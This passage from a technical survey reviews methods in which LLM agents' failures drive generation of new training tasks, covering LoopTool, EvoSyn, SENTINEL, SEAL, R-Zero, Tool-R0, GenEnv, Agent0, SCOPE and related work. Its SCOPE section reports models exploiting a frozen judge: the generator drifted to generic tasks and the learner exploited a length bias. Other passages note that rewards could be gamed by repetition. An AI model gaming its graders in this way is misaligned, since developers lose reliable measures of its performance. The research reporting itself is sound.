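CoEvolve checks its new tasks, but a failure on an existing task can also come from a wrong reference answer. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) checks for such errors in every round. The learner has 8 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model generates and judges the data. Each training example covers a single tool call and consists of the available tools, the conversation so far and a reference call. The learner earns a reward of 1 if its call matches the reference.

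After each round of GRPO, the learner answers every example in that round's training data once, always choosing the most probable next token. If its call matches the reference, LoopTool treats the example as mastered, but may still keep it if the learner was unsure. The measure of uncertainty is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(oᵢ) )

where L is the number of tokens in the output and p(oᵢ) is the probability that the learner gave to token i. A learner that gives every token a probability of 0.98 has a perplexity of 1.02, and at 0.7 it has a perplexity of 1.43. One answer per example costs much less than eight rollouts, but perplexity is an imperfect substitute for a solve rate. The output includes the learner's reasoning as well as its call, so perplexity can be high simply because the reasoning has several natural wordings.

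When the call and the reference differ, the judge compares them and returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What LoopTool does with the example |
|---|---|
| The learner is wrong | Keeps it and generates similar examples |
| The label is wrong | Replaces the label with the learner's call and generates similar examples |
| Both are correct | Keeps it only if the learner's perplexity is high |
| Both are wrong | Discards it |

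Suppose the reference call for the rebooking charges 230 euros, but the learner's call charges the correct 90. The judge makes the correct charge the new label. Without the judge, LoopTool would record a failure and generate more examples like it, possibly with the same labeling mistake. Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing between two existing calls is easier than writing a correct one from scratch.

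The correction can also turn a learner's mistake into the training target, if the judge prefers the mistaken call. The judge reviews only examples where the learner and the reference disagree, so errors they share remain in the data. The judge is also the model that produced the references, so it is more likely to miss the kinds of mistakes it often makes itself.

The 32-billion-parameter model receives the correct call, the wrong call and the judge's explanation of the error, then writes four similar examples that keep the difficulty but change the setting. For the wrong charge, one example might involve a hotel guest who moves to a more expensive room and pays a change fee. The new examples then go through the same checks as the original data.

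LoopTool also generates new data from relabeled examples, although the learner answered those correctly. Some of the new data therefore covers situations where the original label was wrong and the learner had no difficulty.

Each round used 18,304 examples. Failures, relabeled examples and their variants made up 46 percent of the data in the second round and 65 percent in the fourth. Another 27 percent of the fourth round was correct but uncertain examples, and the remaining 8 percent was fresh material from the original dataset.

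The learner scored 71.2 percent on the Berkeley benchmark after the first round and 73.0 percent after the second. Without the label check, the second round reached only 71.3 percent. Leaving out the newly generated variants gave 71.5 percent, but also shrank the dataset by more than a third. When Zhang and colleagues restored its size, the score was 72.4 percent with repeated failed and relabeled examples and 72.5 percent with uncertain examples. The new variants added about half a point over reusing existing data in that round and about one point in the next, less than the label check added in either round.

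### EvoSyn's table of task properties

CoEvolve and LoopTool generate new material from individual traces. EvoSyn, which Yang, Ping and colleagues present in *Know What You Don't Know*, first relates the failures to a table of task properties. The researchers call this table the synthesis space. For airline tasks it begins with six properties:

| Property | Examples of values |
|---|---|
| Task family | Booking, change, cancellation |
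| Expected outcome | Fulfill or refuse |
| Policy | Change fee, refund eligibility |
| Tool use | Search then book, recalculate a price |
| Conversation | Missing information, false claim by the customer |
| Difficulty | Easy, medium, hard |

A *direction* fixes the values of some properties and leaves the others open, for example flight changes that require a price to be recalculated. If α(z) is the number of tasks planned for direction z, the budget for a round is

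Σ α(z) = B

with every α(z) at least zero. A model called the Designer chooses the directions and gives each a budget level from zero to high, or marks it for exploration. It uses the learner's results and the coverage of earlier data, but no fixed formula like the two in the allocation example.

A Planner turns each direction into an outline with a goal, the relevant rules and the expected tool use. Another model writes the concrete task, and a teacher solves it. EvoSyn keeps a task only if it has a trace that can be replayed from the starting state and earns full reward. It then fine-tunes the learner on the traces from all rounds so far.

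After training, a model called the Reflector receives a report of each property value's share of the data and the learner's success rate on it. If one of these values already describes the weakness, the Reflector allocates more of the next round's tasks to it. For example, if the learner often fails when fares differ, more tasks can require it to recalculate the price.

Sometimes the table has no property that captures what makes a task difficult, and the Reflector can add one, up to a limit of one per round. For example, if the table listed only task families, the only response to failures in fare arithmetic would be to generate more flight changes, most of which might not need any arithmetic. A new property must be supported by evidence, take a small number of values, differ from the existing properties and be something the generator can control. Yang, Ping and colleagues tested the generator's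 control over the number of actions that change data. The number they requested matched the number in the finished trace for at least 99.6 percent of tasks.

### From writing to reading

EvoSyn's experiments on CAR-Bench show both kinds of revision. The benchmark simulates an assistant that operates a car's climate control, windows, navigation and other functions. A *write* is a tool call that changes something, such as closing a window, and a *read* only retrieves information, such as the battery level.

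After the first round, the learner failed 92 percent of tasks with at least five writes. The initial table described the order of tool calls but not the number of writes, so the Designer could not directly request tasks with more writes. The Reflector added the number of writes as a property, with the values 0, 1, 2, 3–4 and 5 or more. The share of new tasks with multiple writes then rose from 23 to 57 percent. After the second round, the learner failed 53 percent of tasks with at least five writes.

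Reading had become the learner's more urgent weakness. The learner failed 63 percent of tasks with three or four reads, and these made up only 3.9 percent of the data. For example, a driver might ask the assistant to stop at a charging station only if the battery won't last to the destination, so the assistant must look up several things before acting. The Reflector added the number of reads as another property. The average number of reads per new task rose from 0.97 to 5.02, and the share of tasks with multiple reads rose from 6 to 86 percent. After training, the learner's success rate on such tasks rose from 41 to about 62 percent.

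Across seven task types, those the learner failed more often generally gained a larger share of the next round's data (rank correlation 0.96). This confirms that the allocation of data followed the measured weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that the new allocation caused the later gains, because the learner also trained on more data overall, and task types chosen for their poor results tend to score somewhat higher when measured again, even without training.

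Yang, Ping and colleagues also tested whether the Reflector needed the learner's results to propose these properties. With feedback, it proposed both properties that EvoSyn later adopted. A version without feedback, which was given only the table, the environment and the tools, proposed six others, including reasoning about time, combining information and working out which object the user meant.

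This result shows that the proposals depended on the feedback, but the comparison favors the version with feedback. The Reflector's report can include suggested properties and their values, and its instructions recommend using a suggestion that the generator can carry out. The version without feedback never received these suggestions. The test also counts a proposal as correct only if it matches a property that the version with feedback had led EvoSyn to adopt. Nobody trained a learner on tasks built around the other six proposals, so some of them may also have been useful.

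### The same loop on airline tasks

In the airline experiment, flight changes made up 94 percent of the first round's data, and the learner failed every diagnostic task with three or four writes. The p(1 − p) rule would have given those tasks no budget. After the Reflector added the number of writes as a property, tasks with at least three writes made up 57 percent of the next round's plans. Training on tasks the learner always fails can make sense because EvoSyn uses a teacher's traces, which let the learner practice actions it never completes by itself.

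After the second round, the learner still failed 86 percent of tasks with at least five writes. It also had a new weakness, failing every task in which it had to supply exactly one numerical value. The Reflector responded by adding a property for the kind of calculation needed before an action, with four values: no calculation, adding up several amounts, finding the best option under a constraint, and a calculation that depends on a condition. Each value made up about a quarter of the third round's plans. This property lets the Designer request steps such as working out the 90-euro charge.

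Tasks with many writes also tend to be longer, so the number of writes might predict failure only because it reflects length. Yang, Ping and colleagues checked this by measuring how much information each count gives about whether the learner will fail. The total number of tool calls gave 0.032 units, on a scale where the result of a coin toss gives 0.69. The number of writes added 0.241 once the total was known. Such estimates can be too high when there are few tasks, but the gap suggests that writes made tasks harder, beyond the effect of length.

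The teacher's failures can shift the data away from the chosen budget. Suppose the Designer plans 500 simple tasks and 500 with many writes, and the teacher solves 90 percent of the simple tasks and 40 percent of the write-heavy ones. That leaves 450 simple tasks and 200 write-heavy ones, so the harder half of the plan becomes 31 percent of the data. *PROOF-Gen* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh) reports that 57 percent of a teacher's trials on Tau2-Bench fail and that two thirds of these failures are near misses. It also points out that keeping only successful traces leaves the same hard scenarios uncovered in every training cycle. A developer should therefore calculate the budget from the tasks that survive the filter, as EvoSyn does when it measures coverage.

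### Written diagnoses in SENTINEL and AutoSynthData

SENTINEL describes weaknesses in ordinary language and has no table of properties to maintain. After every 1,536 rollouts, a model called the Controller removes duplicate failures and reads a sample of failed and successful traces. It compares the expected actions with the learner's actions and looks for patterns shared by several traces. Its instructions list twelve possible categories, including choosing the wrong item, leaving out a required change and asking for too many confirmations.

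The Controller also receives the patterns and results from earlier rounds. It raises the priority of weaknesses that keep returning and lowers the priority of those the learner has overcome. It then writes a directive for the generator, which adds at most ten tasks. For example, if the learner often acts on the wrong order, the new tasks involve a customer with overlapping orders.

The diagnoses changed as training progressed. Early failures often involved a missing action, such as never calculating a price difference. Later failures more often involved breaking a rule, such as making the correct change without first getting the customer's confirmation. The examples of success let the generator combine a skill the learner already has with one it lacks.

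SENTINEL gives two different accounts of where a new task's expected actions come from. In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe exploring the environment to produce a new reference trace. Their generator prompt instead starts from a failed task and keeps its expected actions and checks, but changes what the customer says. If those checks were faulty, every new task that reused them would have the same fault. SENTINEL's training filter drops groups in which all rollouts fail, so an impossible task would mainly waste rollouts, but the Controller could still mistake the failures for a weakness in the agent and request more tasks like it.

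ServiceNow's AutoSynthData uses a teacher's successes alongside the learner's failures. This can make a diagnosis more precise when both attempt the same task. If the learner and the teacher find the same Thursday flight but only the teacher subtracts the old fare, the problem is probably the calculation, not the search. The comparison is less informative when they approach the task differently, because many differences between their traces may not affect the outcome.

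### SEAL changes the hints and keeps the tasks

A diagnosis can also change how the learner practices on existing tasks. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must find the price of a flight. It guesses the airport codes, receives an error that no route is available, and gives up. The reward of zero doesn't distinguish this mistake from any other, and the next attempt happens under the same conditions.

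SEAL uses fixed rules to label each turn. The seven labels cover correct behavior and failures such as an unnecessary tool call, a missing one and a wrong final state. A human annotator checked 60 labels and agreed with 57. Rules are more reproducible than a model judge, but they can detect only errors that show up in the tool calls or the resulting data.

The learner's most frequent failures determine which hints appear in later rollouts. If the learner often omits necessary tool calls, for instance, SEAL adds a general instruction to act when a tool is needed. SEAL can also add instructions for recovering from errors. The hints don't contain the reference calls or the answer, and Hu and colleagues remove them when they test the learner.

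The labels also change how strongly GRPO learns from each rollout. Every label has a starting weight w₀, which is higher for errors with a clear remedy. After each step, SEAL calculates a target and moves the current weight a quarter of the way toward it:

target = w₀ × (1 + share × (1 − mean reward) × support)
new weight = 0.75 × old weight + 0.25 × target

"Share" is the label's fraction of all valid labels, and "mean reward" is the average over rollouts that contain the label. "Support" reaches 1 once the label has occurred 32 times. SEAL keeps the target between 0.5 and 2. For example, if missing calls start with a weight of 1.5, make up 40 percent of the labels and occur in rollouts with a mean reward of 0.25, the target with full support is 1.5 × (1 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 1.95. The weight then rises toward the target, from 1.5 to about 1.61. SEAL averages the weights over a rollout's turns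 and multiplies the rollout's GRPO advantage by the result.

If every rollout in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, so multiplying them has no effect. The hints can still help because they may lead to a first success, which would give GRPO a group with mixed results. A very hard task can then become useful without being changed.

SEAL doesn't generate tasks, so it is not a closed task-generation loop in the sense used here. Its tasks, tools and checks stay fixed, so a wrong diagnosis can produce an unhelpful hint but not a new broken task. It also can't provide practice in situations missing from its 400 training examples. If none of them involved a fare difference, the learner could not practice calculating one, even with better hints and different weights.

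## Training the generator on the learner's results

In EvoSyn, CoEvolve and SENTINEL, the learner's results change the generator's instructions but not its weights. A developer can instead train the generator with reinforcement learning, rewarding each task it writes based on how well the learner does on it. Tasks of suitable difficulty get higher rewards, so the generator becomes more likely to write them.

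### R-Zero's reward for divided answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of the same base model. One copy, the generator, writes math questions, and the other, the learner, answers them. Nobody supplies reference answers. The learner answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the question earns

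u = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|

This reward is the simple generator reward from the first section, but it measures how often the answers agree instead of how often they succeed. The reward for a question is 1 if half the answers agree and 0 if all of them do.

The generator could exploit this reward by writing one good question over and over. Huang and colleagues therefore group the questions in a batch that share much of their wording, and subtract each group's share of the batch:

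reward = max(0, u − group size / batch size)

A question with u = 0.6 whose group makes up a quarter of the batch earns 0.35. A badly formatted question earns nothing.

One iteration has three stages:

1. The learner stays frozen while GRPO trains the generator on this reward.
2. The generator stays frozen and writes 8,000 questions. The learner answers each ten times, and only questions on which three to seven answers agree with the most common one go into the training set.
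3. GRPO trains the learner on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

The generator and the learner take turns training, and each stays frozen while the other trains, so each has a fixed target. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) alternates five generator steps with ten learner steps, on the grounds that a single update hardly changes what the learner can do. The learner's accuracy dropped sharply each time it received new questions.

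The weakness of R-Zero's reward is that it measures agreement among the learner's attempts rather than their correctness. Suppose a developer used it for the rebooking task, and six of ten attempts charged 230 euros while four charged the correct 90. The task would receive a reward of 0.8, and training would then teach the learner to charge 230, the majority answer. If all ten attempts made the same mistake, the task would get 0, as if it were too easy. An ambiguous request with two natural readings could get the maximum reward if the attempts split evenly between them. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds disagreement between several solvers to the generator's reward, but several models are likely to disagree on an ambiguous question too.

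Huang and colleagues measured how often the learner's most common answer to a question matched GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct. The answers matched for 79 percent of the questions from the first iteration, 69 percent from the second and 63 percent from the third. The learner's answers became less reliable because the questions had become harder. In a longer run, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 49.1 percent on math benchmarks after the third iteration and 46.5 percent after the fourth.

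No experiment removed only the uncertainty term. The nearest comparison uses an untrained generator. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 in math before training, 45.0 after training with an untrained generator, and 49.9 with a trained one. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.6, 52.1 and 53.7. Training the generator thus accounted for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain but only a third of the larger one's. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the smaller model's math score by 3.3 points. Removing the filter in the second stage lowered its math score by 1.7 points and its general reasoning score by 4.5.

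Other generators get a higher reward the more often the learner fails. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains search agents, sets the reward to 1 minus the learner's solve rate. On its own, this formula gives the highest reward to an impossible task. *SPICE* (2025) compared several rewards in the same setup. The average score was 40.7 with a reward of this kind, 43.6 with R-Zero's reward, and 44.9 with a reward based on the variance of the learner's results. The last two both favor tasks of medium difficulty, which seems to matter more than the exact shape of the reward curve.

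### Tool-R0's difficulty band

With tool calls, a program can replace the majority vote. In *Tool-R0*, the generator writes a request, a menu of tools and a reference call, and the learner succeeds if its call matches the reference. The generator and learner start from the same base model. Before each draft, the system picks a subject area, the number of tools and the number of calls, and puts them in the prompt so that the generator doesn't keep writing the same few tasks.

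Some of the generator's reward comes from checks that don't involve the learner. A program tests whether the output has the right parts and format. A draft then earns 0.4 if the reference call uses a tool on the menu, 0.4 if all required arguments are present, and 0.2 if every value in the call appears in the request. The last check catches missing details, but it also penalizes any task that requires a calculation. The customer's request in the rebooking task doesn't include the correct charge, so the task would lose the 0.2.

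The learner itself also rates each draft's coherence from 1 to 5. Finally, it attempts the task eight times, and its solve rate p determines the difficulty reward d:

```
d = 0                                 if no attempt succeeds
d = 1                                 if 0.25 ≤ p ≤ 0.75
d = exp( −distance² / (2 × 0.12²) )   otherwise
    distance = how far p lies outside the band
```

Suppose the generator writes three drafts from the same specification. Draft A is a request for flights from Rome to Paris on a given date. Draft B adds a return date, two adults, a child and a cabin class. Draft C is a request for a return trip, but its reference call has the two dates swapped. Draft C still passes the automatic checks because every value in the call appears in the request.

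| Draft | Successes | Solve rate | Distance from band | d | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.58 | +0.13 |
| B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | +1.15 |
| C | 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 | −1.29 |

For draft A, d = exp(−0.0156 / 0.0288) = 0.58. The advantages are calculated as if the three drafts form one GRPO group and score the same on every other part of the reward. The generator then becomes more likely to write tasks like B and less likely to write tasks like C, while A has little effect. The learner doesn't have to recognize what is wrong with C. But if the learner swapped the dates in two of its eight attempts, C would get the same reward as B.

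The band also makes the reward less sensitive to chance. With eight attempts, a task whose true solve rate is 0.5 will often have a measured rate of 0.375 or 0.625. The average reward for such a task would be 0.73 under R-Zero's formula, applied to solve rates, and 0.97 under Tool-R0's. *D²Evo* (2026) also uses a band, and it shows its generator real questions that the learner currently solves at a middling rate, to keep the generator from drifting toward trivial or unsolvable questions.

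Tool-R0 follows the same order as R-Zero. In each of three iterations, the generator trains on 2,000 of its own drafts, then stays frozen and writes 10,000 more drafts. The system removes near-duplicates and drafts where the learner's attempts don't support the reference call, keeps 2,000, and trains the learner on them from easy to hard. The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five function-calling benchmarks.

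| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Full method | 47.8 |
| Difficulty reward with hard edges (1 inside the band, 0 outside) | 44.1 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.5 |
| Untrained generator | 41.7 |
| Generator and learner share one set of weights | 30.4 |

Removing the difficulty reward reduced the total gain by 4.3 points, or about a fifth. Using a band with hard edges did only slightly better than removing the reward. A likely reason is that when every draft in a group falls outside the band, they all get the same difficulty reward, so GRPO gets no signal to favor the closest one.

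With an untrained generator, the learner still achieved almost three quarters of the gain it made with a trained one, so most of the improvement came from practicing on synthetic tool calls. Performance fell most when a single model filled both roles. The researchers attribute this to conflicting updates, since the generator has to explore many kinds of task and the learner has to produce exact calls.

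### GenEnv's batches

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, call their generator an environment simulator, although it writes whole tasks and doesn't imitate tools. It has 7 billion parameters, like the learner, and writes batches of variations on a task, each with a way to check the result. If the learner succeeds on k of the n tasks in a batch, the generator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²), where p̂ = k / n

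and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from 0.5. With β = 4, a value chosen here for illustration, success rates of 0.875, 0.25 and 0 would earn 0.57, 0.78 and 0.37. An impossible batch therefore still earns something.

A more serious flaw is that the formula scores a whole batch. If half the tasks in a batch are trivial and the other half impossible, p̂ is 0.5 and the generator gets the full reward. Yet every GRPO group would contain either all successes or all failures, so the learner would get no signal. Guo and colleagues justify the reward with a proof that the expected size of the learner's update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). That proof applies to tasks of similar difficulty, but the reward doesn't guarantee that the tasks in a batch are similar.

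They also prove that, given enough attempts, the reward correctly ranks kinds of task by their distance from 0.5. The guarantee is weak for practical numbers of attempts. If two kinds of task differ in distance by 0.25, the proven upper limit on the chance of ranking them wrongly falls below 5 percent only after 316 attempts at each. The true chance is probably much lower.

GenEnv updates both models in every epoch. The learner trains with GRPO. The generator is fine-tuned on its own tasks, with each task weighted in proportion to exp(R). A penalty keeps the generator's parameters close to their starting values. Before this update, the system drops every batch with a success rate outside 0.4 to 0.6. Within that range, R varies only between 0.96 and 1 if β is 4, so the largest task weight is only about 4 percent above the smallest. Unless β is much larger, the weighting adds little to the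 selection already made by the filter.

GenEnv's ablation is cleaner than R-Zero's because difficulty is the generator's only reward, so removing it means not training the generator. The full method scored 12.3 percent higher on the Berkeley benchmark's validation tasks than the version with an untrained generator, which still wrote new tasks in every epoch. The success rate on generated tasks also rose from 0.14 to between 0.4 and 0.6, as intended. However, Guo and colleagues tested some of the longer tasks one step or one turn at a time, so their results are weaker evidence about whole rollouts. They also compare GenEnv with data that a stronger model wrote in advance, and a later section discusses this kind of comparison.

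### Agent0 pays for tool use

Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, gave R-Zero's learner a Python interpreter and added a term for using it. The generator's reward is

reward = F × max(0, a·u + b·t − r)

where F is 1 for a correctly formatted question and 0 otherwise, u is R-Zero's uncertainty term, and r is the repetition penalty. The tool term t grows with the number of times the learner runs code, up to four, and a and b are weights.

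The uncertainty term alone doesn't identify questions that give good practice in using tools. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) points out that the term measures how confused the learner is, and that a confusing problem may not need a tool. Agent0's extra term solves only part of this, because it counts tool calls whether or not they help. A question that leads the learner to run four pointless scripts gets the same reward from this term as one that needs four calculations.

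Xia and colleagues also use R-Zero's update order and majority vote. They reduce the damage from wrong labels by shrinking the learner's advantages on questions where its answers agree less. Replacing this adjustment with ordinary GRPO lowered the math score by 2 points.

Over three iterations, the questions became harder and involved more code. The learner from the first iteration solved 64 percent of that iteration's questions but 51 percent of the third's, and the average number of tool calls rose from 1.65 to 2.60. Because the reward favored more tool calls, this rise is weak evidence that the questions needed the tool more.

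No ablation removes the uncertainty term by itself. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 58.2 on math. The score was 48.7 without the tool term, 47.9 without the repetition penalty and 46.8 with an untrained generator. All three scores are below the 53.2 that the model reached with the interpreter before any training. In R-Zero, by contrast, training on an untrained generator's questions helped every model tested. Xia and colleagues don't explain why their weaker versions left the model worse than before training, so the size of each drop is a poor measure of what the missing component contributes.

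### SCOPE and tasks that no program can check

A majority vote can't label a report or a travel plan, because no two answers will be identical. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics instead. It makes three copies of one base model to serve as generator, learner and judge. The generator and the learner take turns training. The judge writes and applies the rubrics, and stays frozen throughout.

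Each task starts from a document, which in the experiments is a Wikipedia article. The generator reads it, searches for related material and writes a task. The judge reads the same document and writes a rubric. The learner sees only the task and has to find the information by searching. If the document were an airline's page on ticket changes, the task might be to plan a date change for a family of four, and one criterion might be that the plan includes the 40-euro fee for each ticket. The judge doesn't need to be a stronger model than the learner, because it has the document and the learner doesn't.

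The judge first applies a quality gate. A task passes if the learner can identify the people, places or things it refers to, and if it is based on the document. The learner, frozen at this stage, then makes several attempts, and ḡ is their average rubric score. Apart from a format term, the generator's reward is

gate × max(0, 1 − |ḡ − 0.5| / 0.5)

which is R-Zero's formula again, now with a rubric score. For the learner's training set, SCOPE keeps tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8.

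Kwan and colleagues say the reward peaks where the variance of the feedback is greatest. This holds for pass-or-fail results, but graded scores can average 0.5 without varying at all. A generator's reward could measure the spread of the scores directly, as Autodata's judge for legal questions did.

The closest experiment to an ablation of the difficulty term stopped training the generator after the first iteration. With an 8-billion-parameter learner, the average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 39.7 to only 40.5 over the next two iterations, compared with 43.1 when the generator kept training. The frozen generator's tasks became too easy, with the average rubric score rising to 0.71, while it stayed near 0.5 when both models trained. The experiment tests whether the generator has to keep training as the learner improves, but it doesn't show what the difficulty term contributed in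 the first iteration.

Both the generator and the learner exploited the frozen judge. Without the quality gate, the generator drifted toward generic tasks that were unrelated to the document but still earned middling scores, and the final average was 37.4, slightly below the 37.7 from before training. The learner exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. SCOPE normally reduces the rubric score of answers beyond a certain length. When Kwan and colleagues removed this penalty, the learner cut its reasoning short to leave room for longer answers, and the average fell to 32.8. Freezing the judge stops it from becoming more lenient over time but doesn't remove the biases it already has.

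The choice of rubric writer affected the average more than the choice of grader. Replacing the grader with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by at most 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.5. The smallest model often left out facts from the document, so almost any answer on the topic met its rubrics. A developer who can use a stronger model for only one of the two roles should probably use it to write the rubrics.

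### Optimizing the generator's instructions

The alternative is to keep the generator's weights fixed and search for better instructions. Kulikov and colleagues used an outer loop to rewrite the prompts for Autodata's inner loop, which tests each question on a weak and a strong solver.

The outer loop keeps a collection of prompt versions and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a version, with a strong preference for high scorers. One that succeeds 80 percent of the time is about six times as likely to be picked as one that succeeds 62 percent of the time.
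2. Run it on a sample of 50 training papers. A model reads the solvers' answers and writes an analysis of what went wrong.
3. A coding agent edits the prompts to address the analysis.
4. Test the old and new versions on 25 other papers, and keep the new one only if it scores higher.
5. Record the result in a log that later analyses can read.

A question counts as a success if the weak solver averages at most 65 percent with no attempt above 75, the strong solver averages between 60 and 95, and the gap between the two solvers is at least 20 points. Over 233 iterations, the share of successful questions rose from 62.1 to 79.6 percent.

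The edited prompts require questions that can't be answered without the specific paper, and context that doesn't reveal the paper's solution. They also fix the rubric's format, because weights written as text had caused scoring errors. The most surprising edit removed all negative rubric items, which subtract points for mistakes. These items had often wrongly penalized the strong solver's answers and hadn't helped separate the two solvers. All weights are now positive and no greater than 7.

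This finding may not carry over to agents that take actions, because their rubrics also have to rule out harmful ones, such as changing another customer's booking. It is sensible to test whether penalties are applied correctly before relying on them.

The improvement in the success rate is probably real but overstated. With 25 papers, a success rate near 62 percent has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance determines the result of many comparisons between versions. The optimizer accepted 126 of its 233 edits, or 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Retesting the accepted versions reduces this problem. The final comparison used 100 questions from each version, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17.5-point difference, but the search had also selected the winner on validation papers.

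The optimizer could also raise the success rate without improving the questions. Removing penalties raises the strong solver's scores, so an unchanged question is more likely to pass. Kulikov and colleagues report no results for a learner trained on the optimized version's questions, so it is still unknown how much the outer loop helps training.

### Agents that design the training data

An AI agent can also do the whole job of diagnosing a model and deciding what data it needs. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents do this. Each agent gets a base model with 35 billion parameters, a target benchmark, some example material and a budget of 16 hours and $500 for training. It designs a training set, submits it, sees how the resulting model performs, and tries again. It may also adjust a few approved training settings. The base model, fine-tuning code and evaluation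 are the same for every agent, and every attempt starts from the base model. At the end, the agent chooses which of its trained models to submit.

The researchers tested four agents, two running Claude models and two running GPT models, on six benchmarks in software repair, terminal use, science and mathematics. In 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, the agent improved on its first valid attempt. One GPT agent led on all three benchmarks outside software repair, and three different agents each led one of the repair benchmarks.

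Improvement was unreliable. Among the searches that continued after their best attempt, 78.26 percent ended with a worse one, and the rest matched the earlier best. None could have ended higher, because each search was compared with its own best score. Later attempts can also beat the first by luck. If scores vary from run to run, an agent that made three attempts without getting any better would still beat its first score two times in three. To show that the feedback helped, agents would have to outperform others that made the same number of attempts without seeing any results.

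The records of individual runs show that the stronger ones began by correctly identifying what the learner lacked, checked the training examples before using them, matched them to the behavior that the benchmark required, and kept their best model. Weaker runs misdiagnosed the problem or continued searching after finding a good result. A developer can prevent the second mistake by always keeping the best version so far. Misdiagnosis is harder to prevent, and it is a risk in any loop where a model interprets the learner's failures.

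### Weights or instructions

Training the generator takes many attempts by the learner. Tool-R0's generator trains on 2,000 drafts per iteration with eight attempts at each, or 16,000 attempts before the learner trains on anything. This is practical when each attempt is one short answer. For the long computer-use tasks of Wang, Wu and colleagues, the same procedure would take 1.3 million tool calls and 66 billion input tokens per iteration. *Dr. Zero* (2026) similarly describes earlier methods as computationally intensive for search agents that work over many turns.

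Revising instructions can take much less compute, because a model can learn from a few failed traces that the learner has already produced. A systematic search loses much of this advantage. If Autodata's outer loop ran each version once per validation paper, its 233 iterations took over 11,600 runs of the inner loop for validation alone, and each run can involve several drafts and many solver attempts. But the developer can reuse the resulting prompts for new papers without optimizing them further.

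A trained generator is also less stable than one guided by instructions. It needs its own weights, a smooth reward and a penalty for repetition, and it will exploit any gap in the checks, as SCOPE's generator did without the quality gate. Each of these safeguards had a measurable effect in at least one system. Instructions can go wrong too, as the failed revisions in RSIBench-Data show. A developer can easily restore the previous prompt, and can also save earlier weights, but noticing that something has gone wrong is harder.

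A person can read an edited prompt and object to it. Anyone at the airline could see that a new instruction had dropped the penalties from a rubric, and ask whether the rule about other customers' bookings had been dropped too. A change in the generator's weights shows up only in the tasks it writes afterward, so the developer has to sample those tasks and track measures such as solve rates and the number of tool calls. Even with prompt edits, though, nobody can tell from the text which of the 126 accepted edits raised the success rate.

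The two routes can also work together. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the generator writes tasks from a stored diagnosis of the learner's weaknesses, and GRPO trains it with R-Zero's uncertainty reward and repetition penalty. The diagnosis can direct the generator toward tasks about fare differences, and the reward can adjust their difficulty, which is hard to specify in words.

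## How loops narrow, drift and over-fit over many rounds

R-Zero's learner got worse in its fourth iteration, and the decline continued in a longer run. Li, He and colleagues (*R-Diverse*, 2026) ran R-Zero for five iterations with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its math average fell from 49.1 percent after the third iteration to 42.9 percent after the fifth, almost the same as before training. An 8-billion-parameter model declined less, from 54.7 to 53.1 percent.

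A developer can't tell from a falling score alone what went wrong. The generator may keep writing the same few kinds of task, or the learner may lose old skills while it trains on new data. The learner, generator and judge may converge on the same wrong answers. The loop may also overfit to its own diagnostic tasks and simulated tools, so the score the developer watches can keep rising while real performance stalls. Several of these failures can occur at once, and they need different remedies.

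### Narrowing: the same tasks in new words

R-Zero's repetition penalty only checks for similar wording within a single batch. The generator can therefore return to a type of question that earned high rewards two iterations ago, or change the story and keep the calculation. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels may need the same equations but share few words. When Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero, the penalty kept falling while repetition rose, both within and between iterations. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar earlier ones, and judged 71 percent of the new questions to be duplicates at first and 84 percent by the end.

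Their own method, R-Diverse, compares the procedures that questions require. A code model translates each question into a Python function with generic variable names, and another model turns the function into a vector. The system stores the vectors of all usable questions from earlier iterations. If s_max is a new question's similarity to its closest match in this memory, and s_mean is its average similarity to everything in it, the penalty is

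0.5 × max(0, s_max − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, s_mean − 0.25)

A question with a closest match of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 receives a penalty of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, half the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5 in this implementation. With R-Diverse, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6 percent after five iterations, and the share of duplicates fell from 59 to 53 percent. Removing the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of procedures lowered it by 2.1.

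In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) block R-Zero's generator from using a random 15 or 25 percent of its vocabulary, except for tokens that the question format requires. The blocked set changes with each batch, so the generator can't keep using a fixed template. With an 8-billion-parameter learner, blocking 25 percent raised average accuracy after five iterations from 39.4 to 43.8 percent. About 70 percent of that gain came from two of the six benchmarks, and on one of these the baseline's score has a standard error of 7.7 points. With a 4-billion-parameter learner, blocking 15 percent raised the average by 1.0 point, and blocking 25 percent lowered it by 1.8.

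A separate test suggests that the questions themselves had improved. The researchers took the questions from the last iteration of the 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model scored 41.3 percent when trained on the vocabulary-dropout questions and 38.2 percent when trained on the ordinary R-Zero questions.

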